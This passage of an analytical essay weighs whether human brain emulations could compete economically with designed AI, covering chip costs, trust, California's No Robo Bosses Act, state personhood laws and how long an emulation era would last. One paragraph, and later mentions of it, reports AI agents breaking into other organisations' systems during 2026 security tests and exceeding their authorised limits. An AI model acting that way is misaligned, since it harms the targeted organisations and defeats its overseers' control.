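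The calculation assumes that AI companies compete on price. If a monopolist charged three times its costs, an emulation could survive with a third of the AI's output per chip. That markup would be enough for the emulation in the table to survive, but not for one that was a thousand times less productive.

### Hardware that only emulations can use

Emulations could survive with a lower output per chip if they ran on cheaper hardware that AI couldn't use. In the example, the emulation manages 40 storms for every 50 the AI does, so it would break even if its special chips rented for $1.60 an hour and ordinary chips rented for $2.

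Once built, brain-like chips would have no better use than running emulations, so their owner would accept any rent that covered electricity and upkeep. A company with enough of them for 1,000 emulations might keep all 1,000 working until the hardware wore out, perhaps for five years. Replacing the hardware would be harder to justify, because the factories, land and electricity needed to make and run new chips could serve AI instead. Emulations would therefore face the same competition from AI when companies decided what to build.

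Emulations would last longer only if a dollar spent on their hardware kept earning as much as a dollar spent on AI hardware. Hanson gives some reason to think the best hardware for each might differ, because brains suit many slow processors working in parallel, while most written software suits fewer, faster ones. But language models already run on highly parallel chips, and if brain-like hardware became very cheap, engineers would try hard to run AI on it.

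### A cap on designed AI

A general limit on data centres, like the one Smith favours to protect humans, wouldn't protect emulations, since they would run in data centres too. The limit would have to apply only to designed AI. The price of AI's work could then rise above *r*/*a*, and chips that AI companies were barred from using would become cheaper.

The number of emulations this could support depends on how many chips the cap left over. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027. If the law kept designed AI off half of those chips, they could run at most 2,500 emulations at 20,000 chips each. Few of these emulations would find work, because a human professional would be around 200 times cheaper. If an emulation needed only 100 chips, roughly the point where it would cost the same as a professional,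 those 50 million chips could run 500,000 emulations.

The arrangement would last as long as governments enforced it, which might be decades. But the temptation to run illegal AI would grow as AI improved, because each hidden chip running AI could do the work of more and more chips running emulations.

### Buyers who want a person

Some buyers might pay extra for work done by a person and consider an emulation a person. If they pay *k* times as much, the emulation needs only *a*/*k* units per chip-hour to break even. In the storm example, a premium of 25% would be enough. An emulation a thousand times less productive than AI would need buyers willing to pay a thousand times as much.

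Economists disagree about how much work falls into this category. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since people watch sport partly for human struggle and achievement. Restrepo suspects that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch in many other jobs. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as the world's best were always available and knew them perfectly. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares such jobs to the horses that people still keep, largely for entertainment. Far fewer horses have work now than before the car.

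The number of emulations the market would support would equal buyers' total spending divided by the cost of running each one. If each cost about $350 million a year to run, $35 billion of annual spending would support 100. If that cost fell to $100,000 a year, the same spending would support 350,000.

This demand has no obvious end, since it doesn't depend on AI being bad at the work. But biological humans would compete for the same customers without having to pay for chips to run on, and some buyers might not regard an emulation as a person. Whether they do depends partly on trust and law.

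### Emulations that live on capital

An emulation with enough savings could ignore the break-even condition. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation could make most humans much richer even as wages collapsed, because people also earn income from investments. The same could be true of emulations, though they would need a lot of money to start with.

An emulation needs savings equal to its yearly running cost divided by its investment return after inflation. At $350 million a year and a 5% return, that is $7 billion. Running more slowly might not save much, because a slow emulation still fills the same memory. It would save more by spending most of the year switched off and stored on disks, and renting chips for a short period. Ignoring the cost of the disks, running for one week a year would cost about $6.7 million and require $134 million in savings.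 Running for one hour a year would require $800,000.

Emulations with a combined wealth of $1 trillion could therefore keep about 140 emulations running all the time, or about 7,400 running for a week each year. If running an emulation for a full year cost only $100,000, the same wealth would support 500,000 full-time. Copying wouldn't increase these totals, because a copy needs its own fortune or has to share the original's. Most of the money would probably have to come from people who were rich before their scans, or from emulations that worked in the early years. In Hanson's economy, later workers would earn too little above their running costs to save much.

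They could live this way indefinitely if their income kept up with chip rents. If AI companies bid rents up from $2 to $4, a $7 billion fund would pay for an emulation to run for only half of each year. Owning chips would protect it from this. An emulation that needed 20,000 chips could buy 40,000, rent half of them to AI companies, and use the income for electricity and replacements. Its income would then rise with rents. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, so chips could be a very good investment.

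The arrangement would also require secure property rights. Barnett warns that humans could lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution after AI arrives. Emulations would be even more exposed, since whoever controlled the data centre could switch them off. Even if nobody did, an emulation running on chips it owned would give up about $350 million a year in rent that an AI company would pay for them.

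## Whether trust and law would favour emulations

Customers might pay an emulation enough to cover the cost of its chips if they trusted it more than designed AI. A law that barred designed AI from a job would help even more, because the emulation would no longer have to compete with AI for it. People who want emulations to come first have mostly argued on safety grounds and said little about wages, but their reasons for trusting an emulation would matter to an employer too.

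### Why people might trust an emulation

People spend their lives learning to predict other people, so an airline that hired an emulated duty manager would know roughly what she wanted and what might tempt her. It could also check the original woman's record. If she ran an airport's operations for twenty years and never falsified a safety report, that is evidence of how her copy would behave. A newly trained AI model has no comparable record. Contracts, professional codes and the threat of dismissal also work on minds like hers, because people developed them to control one another.

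Emulation could make such a record more detailed. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that emulated people could use copies of themselves to test for bias. For example, two copies of a judge could hear the same argument from people who appeared to be of different races, to see whether the copies reached different conclusions. Karnofsky thinks even reluctant people might have to take such tests, because others would ask for the results. Good results would be valuable in any job that depends on fairness, though he doesn't argue that trust would win emulations work.

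Other supporters of emulation see it as a hedge against unsafe AI. They argue that a copied person keeps roughly human values, whereas designed AI may not have them at all. If emulated people were cheap and fast, an emulation could approve every important action that an AI proposed, which would take human staff too long. A participant in an online discussion said that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute once broadly agreed that the world would probably be safer if emulations came first. The participant added that further analysis could easily change this conclusion.

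### What reliability is worth

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined one of the attacks. Both companies then paused some of their training, and OpenAI reportedly shelved a new model that did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. These pauses show that unpredictable AI disrupts the work of the companies that make it. They are weaker evidence that customers would pay for an alternative, since both companies kept selling AI throughout.

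A simple formula shows how much more an employer should pay for a reliable worker. An emulation is worth its extra cost if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that designed AI causes a serious loss while doing the job, *q* is the same chance for the emulation, *L* is the size of the loss, and *c* is the extra cost of using the emulation.

Suppose an emulation would spend an hour checking a bank transfer that could lose $100 million. At the LessWrong memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, it is worth hiring if it reduces the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 2,500. That seems quite possible. But if the most the bank could lose is $10,000, even a perfect emulation costs more than it could save. While emulations are this expensive, trust would get them hired only for rare decisions with very high stakes.

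Emulations would also have to compete with humans for those decisions. A human professional could check the same transfer for $200. She also has familiar motives and a record, and the courts can send her to prison. The memo makes a similar point about political legitimacy, arguing that emulations would add little to the oversight of AI when biological humans with AI tools could do it much more cheaply. To justify its higher price, an emulation would have to do something humans can't, such as checking thousands of decisions a minute. That would take something like Hanson's very fast ems, which 2026 chips cannot run.

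### How far a person's record carries over

The original duty manager's record is good evidence about the emulation only if the copy is very accurate. According to the memo, slight errors in an emulation's learning rules could alter its personality, much as drugs do. The copy might remember working honestly for twenty years and still be more reckless than the original manager, and a short test might not reveal the difference.

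Even an accurate copy would face situations the original never did. She might work alongside a hundred copies of herself, or know that her employer could restart her from an earlier backup. An honest career in an airport office is weak evidence of how anyone would behave under those conditions.

Her speed would also make her harder to supervise. Commenting on a post by Caplan, Peter McCluskey points out that a typical em whose human owner checked on it once a day would experience about three years between checks. He compares this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago, when owners had to trust a ship's crew for years at a time. A firm could put emulated managers in charge of emulated staff, but then it would have to trust the managers.

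Copying also undermines the common safeguard of having two people approve anything important. If 1 in 100 officials would take a bribe, and a bank picks two of them independently, the chance that both would take it is 1 in 10,000. If the bank uses two copies of the same official, a briber who can corrupt one can probably corrupt the other, so the chance is close to 1 in 100. The bank could avoid this by using emulations of different people, but it would need a second person who was good at the job and willing to be scanned.

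Designed AI has the same weakness, as the attack involving hundreds of agents suggests. But the memo argues that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than they could inside an emulated brain, and that they will have put far more effort into testing the model. The first claim is only partly reassuring, because researchers can still explain only some of what a model does. And in 2026 the agents still exceeded their limits despite all that testing, though developers can retrain a model after such failures.

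Some customers would probably trust a well-tested emulation more than the AI of 2026. This advantage would shrink as AI became more reliable, and an emulation that arrived in the 2040s would have to be more trustworthy than the AI of that time.

### Who counts as a human under California's firing law

Laws could give emulations work that they would lose in an open market. In August 2026 the California legislature approved the No Robo Bosses Act. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said it would be the first law of its kind in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The governor signed the act on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2027.

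*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an "automated decision system" to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have "a human" corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can't use a decision that the human can't corroborate. The employee must also receive a written notice with contact details for a human who can explain more.

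Suppose an emulated manager wants to dismiss a baggage handler. She probably counts as an automated decision system under the Act, which covers computer processes derived from artificial intelligence. The Act defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include a "machine-based system" that works out from its inputs how to affect the world. Her lawyers could reply that she derives from a human brain, and that she gives full reasons rather than the "simplified output" mentioned in the definition of an automated decision system. If they won, she could dismiss people without a human check, which would give her an advantage over designed AI.

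She would have a harder time qualifying as the human who corroborates an AI's decision. The Act doesn't define "human", presumably because its drafters saw no need to. A court today would probably take the word to mean a living member of the species. The work reserved for humans would then go to biological people, and the Act would treat the emulation much like the software it regulates.

Even if she did qualify, this rule wouldn't create work for many emulations. It reserves only the review of disciplinary decisions for humans, and a human can do that for a few hundred dollars. The Act's civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would pay for 45 seconds of an emulation at $40,000 an hour, though courts can also award punitive damages. A long emulation era would need rules that reserved far more work for humans and counted emulations as human.

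### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Legislators in several US states are moving in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or passed laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. It lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah as having passed them. But Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing their bill, which now only defines "person".

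Tennessee seems to have joined the list. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed an exclusion in April, although in June The Regulatory Review still described the bill as pending. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, but the bill apparently went no further. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to revive some of his ideas.

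None of these legislators seem to have had emulations in mind, so how their laws would apply depends on the wording.

| Law or bill | Relevant wording | Probable status of an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | No personhood for artificial intelligence or inanimate objects | Not a person |
| Utah (2024) | The same, and "human being" means a member of *Homo sapiens* | Not a person |
| Tennessee (2026) | AI falls outside "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Not a person if it counts as AI |
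| Ohio (bill only) | "AI" includes any software that can simulate humanlike thinking | Not a person, and unable to manage a company or own property |

An emulation's best argument in Utah would be that her intelligence is natural and only her hardware is artificial. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) doesn't define artificial intelligence, so a court might accept this. But the chapter also denies personhood to inanimate objects, which would probably include the computer she runs on. A court would also be hard to persuade that a program with no living cells belongs to a biological species.

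Ohio's bill would have much more serious effects if it passed. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as managers or directors of a company, so an airline could not formally appoint an emulated duty manager. She could not own a bank account, and anything she earned would legally belong to whoever had developed or operated her, so she could not live on savings after her wages fell. Her owner or user would be responsible for any harm she caused, because an AI system could not be liable itself. Nobody could sue her for breaking a promise, which would remove one reason to trust her.

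Some emulations might avoid these limits by working through companies, which are legal persons almost everywhere. Liebman cites a scholar who thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of companies that AI might operate. But the company's human owners could still replace an emulation with cheaper AI.

The supporters' reasons suggest that some would treat emulations differently from designed AI and others wouldn't. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Maynard says AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and he wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents. That concern applies to emulations too, since an owner could order a copy to break the law and then blame the copy. When asked how he knew that AI would never have inner experience, the sponsor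 of the Ohio bill answered that humans bear God's image, which he might or might not extend to a copy of a human brain.

Legislators can change these laws, but The Regulatory Review points out that none expires automatically. It proposes a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a scientific body reports that understanding of AI minds has changed. Without such a provision, an emulation built in the 2040s might first have to overturn a law from 2022. A court could strike down Utah's law sooner. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), a lawsuit by an animal rights group, calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

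Nothing in legal theory prevents a state from recognising emulations as legal persons. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, and ships and cities have qualified. A rival "bundle" theory treats personhood as a collection of separate rights and duties. A state using this approach could let an emulation sign contracts and pay damages without granting her a minimum wage, and the choice of rights would matter a great deal to her employer.

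### What an emulation's rights would cost

Legal personhood would bring burdens as well as privileges. A commenter on Econlib argues that an emulated brain would first demand the same treatment as everyone else, starting with the minimum wage. Firms would then prefer to build AI that has no feelings and makes no demands.

The effect of a minimum wage depends on how much emulations cost to run. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, a minimum wage of $15 an hour would hardly matter. But if running an em costs $100 a year, the invented price used earlier, competition in Hanson's economy would hold its yearly pay to about $400. A minimum wage of $15 an hour for 2,000 hours comes to $30,000, or 75 times as much. Few ems would find work at that price unless designed AI were barred from competing.

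A right to rest could triple the cost of an emulation's labour, whatever the price of computing. An emulation that works eight hours a day and runs for the other sixteen uses three hours of computing for each hour of work. Her employer could avoid the extra cost by restarting her each morning from a rested state, as Bostrom imagined, but a law that protected her memories might forbid it.

The right to go on existing would most hurt businesses that use short-lived copies. Suppose a firm copies an emulation for a single eight-hour job, which costs $320,000 to run. If the law entitled the copy to one hour of running time every year for ever, the firm would have to set aside another $800,000 at a 5% return, raising the cost of the job to three and a half times the original. Storing the copy without running it would be far cheaper, but a judge might reasonably doubt that a stored copy goes on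 existing.

California's Act protects "any person employed by an employer", so if an emulation counted as a person, a firm that let an algorithm decide which copies to dismiss would need a human to corroborate each decision. A firm that made 1,000 copies in the morning and closed most of them down by evening might need many human reviewers.

Caplan doubts that emulations would get any of these rights. He thinks most people wouldn't see them as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either, and that employers would pick docile people to copy and punish copies that underperformed. In his view, most emulations would effectively be slaves, but this doesn't trouble him because he thinks they wouldn't be conscious. Karnofsky assumes they would be, and warns that without enforceable human rights, anyone with a server could copy people, experiment on them and force them to work.

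Emulations without rights would be cheaper but much less trustworthy. Suppose a bank hires an emulated auditor whose owner can delete her or secretly torture her. The bank could learn little from her honest record about what she would sign under that threat. A human auditor can resign and report her employer, but an emulation could do so only if the law protected her, which would make her more expensive. Emulations therefore probably could not be both cheap and independent, and the jobs where trust is most valuable require independence.

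### A lasting limit on designed AI

The best legal protection for emulations would be a lasting limit on designed AI. It would cover almost every job, whereas a rule like California's covers one kind of decision, and it would still protect emulations when AI became more trustworthy. Emulations would also not need to match AI's output per chip, though they would still have to become much cheaper to compete with humans.

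If governments imposed such a limit now, it would have to last about 20 years just to reach the first human emulation, even on Schons's optimistic estimate. If the limit had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 13% chance of lasting 40. With a 2% yearly risk, those chances would be 67% and 45%. A later halt could be shorter, because advanced AI might develop emulations in a year or two. But governments would then have to let very capable AI run brain research while preventing anyone from using it to build better AI.

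The limit would also have to exempt emulations, but a limit that used current legal definitions of AI would restrict them too. Ohio's bill covers any software that can simulate humanlike thinking, and California's Act covers machine-based systems generally. A usable definition would probably have to refer to the scan, for example by exempting software that reproduces the brain of an identified person who agreed to it.

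Exceptions could weaken the limit from the start. California's Act doesn't apply where federal law or a federal contract requires an automated system for defence or aircraft development, and unions can waive it in a collective agreement. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that amendments also removed a worker's right to sue for damages and made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional, where earlier versions had required it. These compromises are ordinary for a labour law, but a similar defence exemption in a limit on AI would let research continue in the organisations with the strongest reasons to pursue it, and they could later share or sell what they had built.

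Companies' own pauses are an even weaker reason to expect an emulation era. The AI companies that paused training in 2026 did so to improve their safeguards and meant to resume afterwards. Such a pause makes AI a more dependable competitor to emulations.

Emulations could help keep a limit on AI in place. Some supporters of emulation expect emulated people to demand strict policing of large computers, because any unsupervised server could hold stolen copies of them. That policing would also make illegal AI harder to hide. Karnofsky adds that a society of digital people could be unusually stable, since its members need not age or die and its rulers could program their virtual world to block certain changes. Such a society might keep a ban on AI in force for centuries. The ban wouldn't bind anyone outside it, though, and a rival country would have more to gain from building AI as AI became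 more productive than the emulations it would replace.

Emulations would also be well suited to breaking the limit, because a secret AI laboratory staffed by copies would need no offices. Other firms might stay within the law and gradually replace parts of their emulations with designed software. Regulators would have to decide how much of the original brain an emulation must keep, and competition would push firms to keep as little as the rules allowed.

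## How long an emulation era would last, by three clocks

Without a ban on designed AI, Hanson expects the age of ems to be short. He told Klein that it "may only last a year or two". He defined the age for Horgan as beginning when ems are cheap enough to displace humans from almost all jobs and ending when the economy changes again, perhaps because designed AI overtakes ems.

The two years don't include the transition from today's growth to monthly doubling, which Hanson says in his talk could take up to about ten years. Ems would be earning wages for some of that time, so if the era is counted from when they first do a large share of the world's paid work, it might last several years.

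### Why Hanson calls two years an era

Hanson compares eras by how much the economy grows in them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) divides the last two million years into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own growth rate. In his preferred model, world output doubled about nine times in the hunting era and between seven and eight times in the farming era. The two eras were therefore about equally long by this measure, although hunting lasted hundreds of times longer in years. In a later version of the paper, Hanson sums this up as growth by "a factor of a few hundred" in each era.

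An em economy that doubled every month would match that in eight or nine months. In two years it would double 24 times, multiplying output about 17 million times. Hanson's figures for the hunting, farming and industrial eras add up to about 26 doublings by 2000, so two years of the em economy would bring nearly as much growth as those eras combined.

By this standard two years is generous, and in the 2000 paper twenty doublings is more than any era has had so far. If the em era lasted only as many doublings as the hunter or farmer era, it would end in under nine months. It could be shorter still, since in Hanson's preferred model the next economy would double every one to two and a half weeks.

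The doubling time could also be much longer. Another model in the same paper fits the historical data almost as well and allows anything from under three weeks to four years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a more recent post in which Hanson expects the economy to double "every few months or faster". If each doubling took three months, the economy would double eight times in two years, still about as many times as it did during the farming era.

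### The same two years on each clock

Two years is half a US presidential term on the calendar. The economy would double 24 times in that period, which would take 360 years at today's rate of one doubling every 15 years. An em that ran at 1,000 times human speed throughout would experience 2,000 years, about the time since the early Roman Empire.

The last two figures are less independent than they look, because Hanson chose the speed partly to suit the growth rate. Faster minds notice shorter signal delays, so they have to live closer together. Hanson says in his talk that ems at 16 times human speed would need to be within about 1,000 kilometres of each other to talk normally, and his chapter summaries put the limit at 15 kilometres for ems at 1,000 times. But if ems run too slowly, their jobs change before their careers are over. He chose 1,000 times as a compromise. At that speed one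 month feels like 83 years, so an em can spend most of a career in an economy that doubles only once.

The 2,000 subjective years therefore span about 24 doublings of the economy, each lasting most of an em's career. If the economy doubled every three months instead, ems could run at a third of the speed and have equally stable careers, but they would experience only about 670 subjective years in two years.

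### One worker's career

Hanson told Klein that an em could work for "perhaps a subjective century" before it had to retire to a slower speed. At 1,000 times human speed, a century takes just over five weeks, so about twenty such careers would fit into two years one after another. Hanson's chapter summaries give a vaguer limit of a "subjective few centuries". If that means three, a career would take about 16 weeks, and between six and seven would fit into two years.

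The lawyer's working life would seem fairly calm to her, because the economy would slightly more than double during it. Today it doubles nearly three times over a 40-year career.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that emulations on hardware like today's would run at no more than five times human speed. At that speed, an emulated worker would have only ten subjective years in a two-year era. She would be a tenth of the way through her career when the era ended, and the economy would have grown 17-million-fold since she started. Much of her training would be useless within months.

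An economy of such slow and expensive emulations probably wouldn't double every month, though. The table shows how long 24 doublings would take under different assumptions.

| Economy doubles every | Speed of the emulations | Calendar years | Subjective years | Century-long careers in succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1,000 times human | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 3 months | 1,000 times human | 6 | 6,000 | 60 |
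| Month | 5 times human | 2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Year | 5 times human | 24 | 120 | 1.2 |

The last row seems the most realistic for early emulations, but it assumes that designed AI would still need 24 doublings to overtake them. If AI research moved faster than the rest of the economy, the emulation era would last less than 24 years.

### Copies, retirees and slow physical work

Almost no emulation would live through 2,000 subjective years. According to Hanson's chapter summaries, spurs (copies that end or retire within a working day) would do most of the work. Many of their tasks would take about a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. A spur might remember fifty years of the original's life but live for only a subjective hour itself.

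In his talk, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one carries on to the next day. After twenty years, the plumber remembers an easy life of working no more than two hours a day. But his copies have done about 14.6 million hours of plumbing, nearly 1,700 years of nonstop work, and he remembers a thousandth of it.

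Retired ems would experience much less of the era than workers. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, some ems would live whole lifetimes while others were starting on a single thought. A retired em that slowed to 1% of a typical working speed to save money would run at ten times human speed, so the two years would feel like twenty. At a thousandth of human speed, the era would feel like about 17 hours. Hanson thinks the slowest ems might run a billion times slower than humans, and for them it would feel like less than a tenth of a second.

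Slow retirement makes savings last longer, but the retiree has to rely on the outside world for longer. An em that wanted another thousand subjective years at a thousandth of human speed would need somebody to keep its computer running for a million calendar years. Hanson acknowledges that the instability of em civilisation would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live.

Physical work would take as long as it does now, unless the machines improved. Lab-grown neurons, for example, would still need one to three months to mature. For an emulated neuroscientist running at 1,000 times human speed, that would be a wait of 83 to 250 subjective years, which could be longer than her career. If a project had 30 steps that each took a month, such as building a factory, and each step depended on the one before, it would take two and a half years. It could not finish within the era, however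 many subjective years its planners had.

### How much life the era would contain

The total amount of life in an emulation era is

number of emulations × speed × calendar years

Suppose that one million emulations run at 1,000 times human speed for two years. Together they would live two billion subjective years. The world's roughly eight billion humans would live 16 billion years in that time, eight times as many. If cost is proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, the same money could pay for a billion emulations at human speed. The total would still be two billion years, but the era would last two years for each emulation instead of 2,000.

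Hanson expects far more than a million ems. Reason mentions clans of billions or even trillions of copies. In two calendar years, a billion emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through two trillion subjective years, 125 times as many as humans would.

A growing population would also concentrate this life near the end of the era. If the number of ems doubled every month along with the economy, about half of all this life would fall in the last month. Leaving aside short-lived copies, more than half of the workers who ever started a five-week career would not have finished it when the era ended, so whatever came next would matter a great deal to most of them.

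### Which clock to use

Economic doublings are the best unit for forecasting when designed AI will overtake emulations, provided that AI research speeds up about as much as other innovation, as Hanson expects. If experiments or chip factories limit how fast that research can go, calendar time is a better unit.

Biological humans would have to plan by the calendar, because they would still think and pass laws at their usual speed. If a new law took nine months to come into force, an economy that doubled monthly would grow about 500-fold in the meantime. Hanson told Klein that people should prepare by making sure they have assets or insurance and that regulators can adapt quickly.

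The safety of human investments would also depend on how much subjective time passed for the ems. In *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, a discussion of one of Hanson's talks, one commenter sees no reason for ems to seize human investments, since workers today don't band together to rob retirees. Another points out that Hanson was describing ems that live 500 years in a month. An investor who waited two weeks to cash out would be relying on institutions to last longer than the United States has existed. The first commenter is probably right that ems would have no special motive to rob humans. But human property could also disappear in a war or a change of government, and many subjective centuries would give ems more time for either to happen.

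The ems' own welfare depends on how much they experience and how good it is. Judging this depends partly on how one thinks about short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs. He compares a spur to someone at a party who has taken a drug and won't remember the night. He predicts that spurs would see their end as forgetting rather than dying, because a competitive economy would select ems that felt this way, but he doesn't claim that they would be right. If they were right, the era would contain long lives with much forgotten, rather than mostly lives that lasted a few hours.

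Subjective time is probably the best guide to cultural change, but 2,000 subjective years would probably change em culture less than the last 2,000 years changed ours. Spurs would pass on little of what they learned, and most ems would be copies of the same few hundred people. Hanson also expects older ems to prefer peace to excitement. Human culture changes partly because young people replace old ones. Two thousand years spans about 80 human generations, but only about 20 century-long em careers.

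A long subjective era wouldn't make emulations more competitive. If every owner doubled the speed of their emulations from 1,000 to 2,000 times human speed, the two years would feel like 4,000, but each emulation would also cost twice as much to run, so its work would be no cheaper. A firm that could get the same work for less from designed AI would still switch to it on the same day. Hanson could accept this, because his case that emulations would keep their jobs rests on how well brains do certain kinds of work. He uses subjective time to argue that two years would be long enough for a society worth studying.
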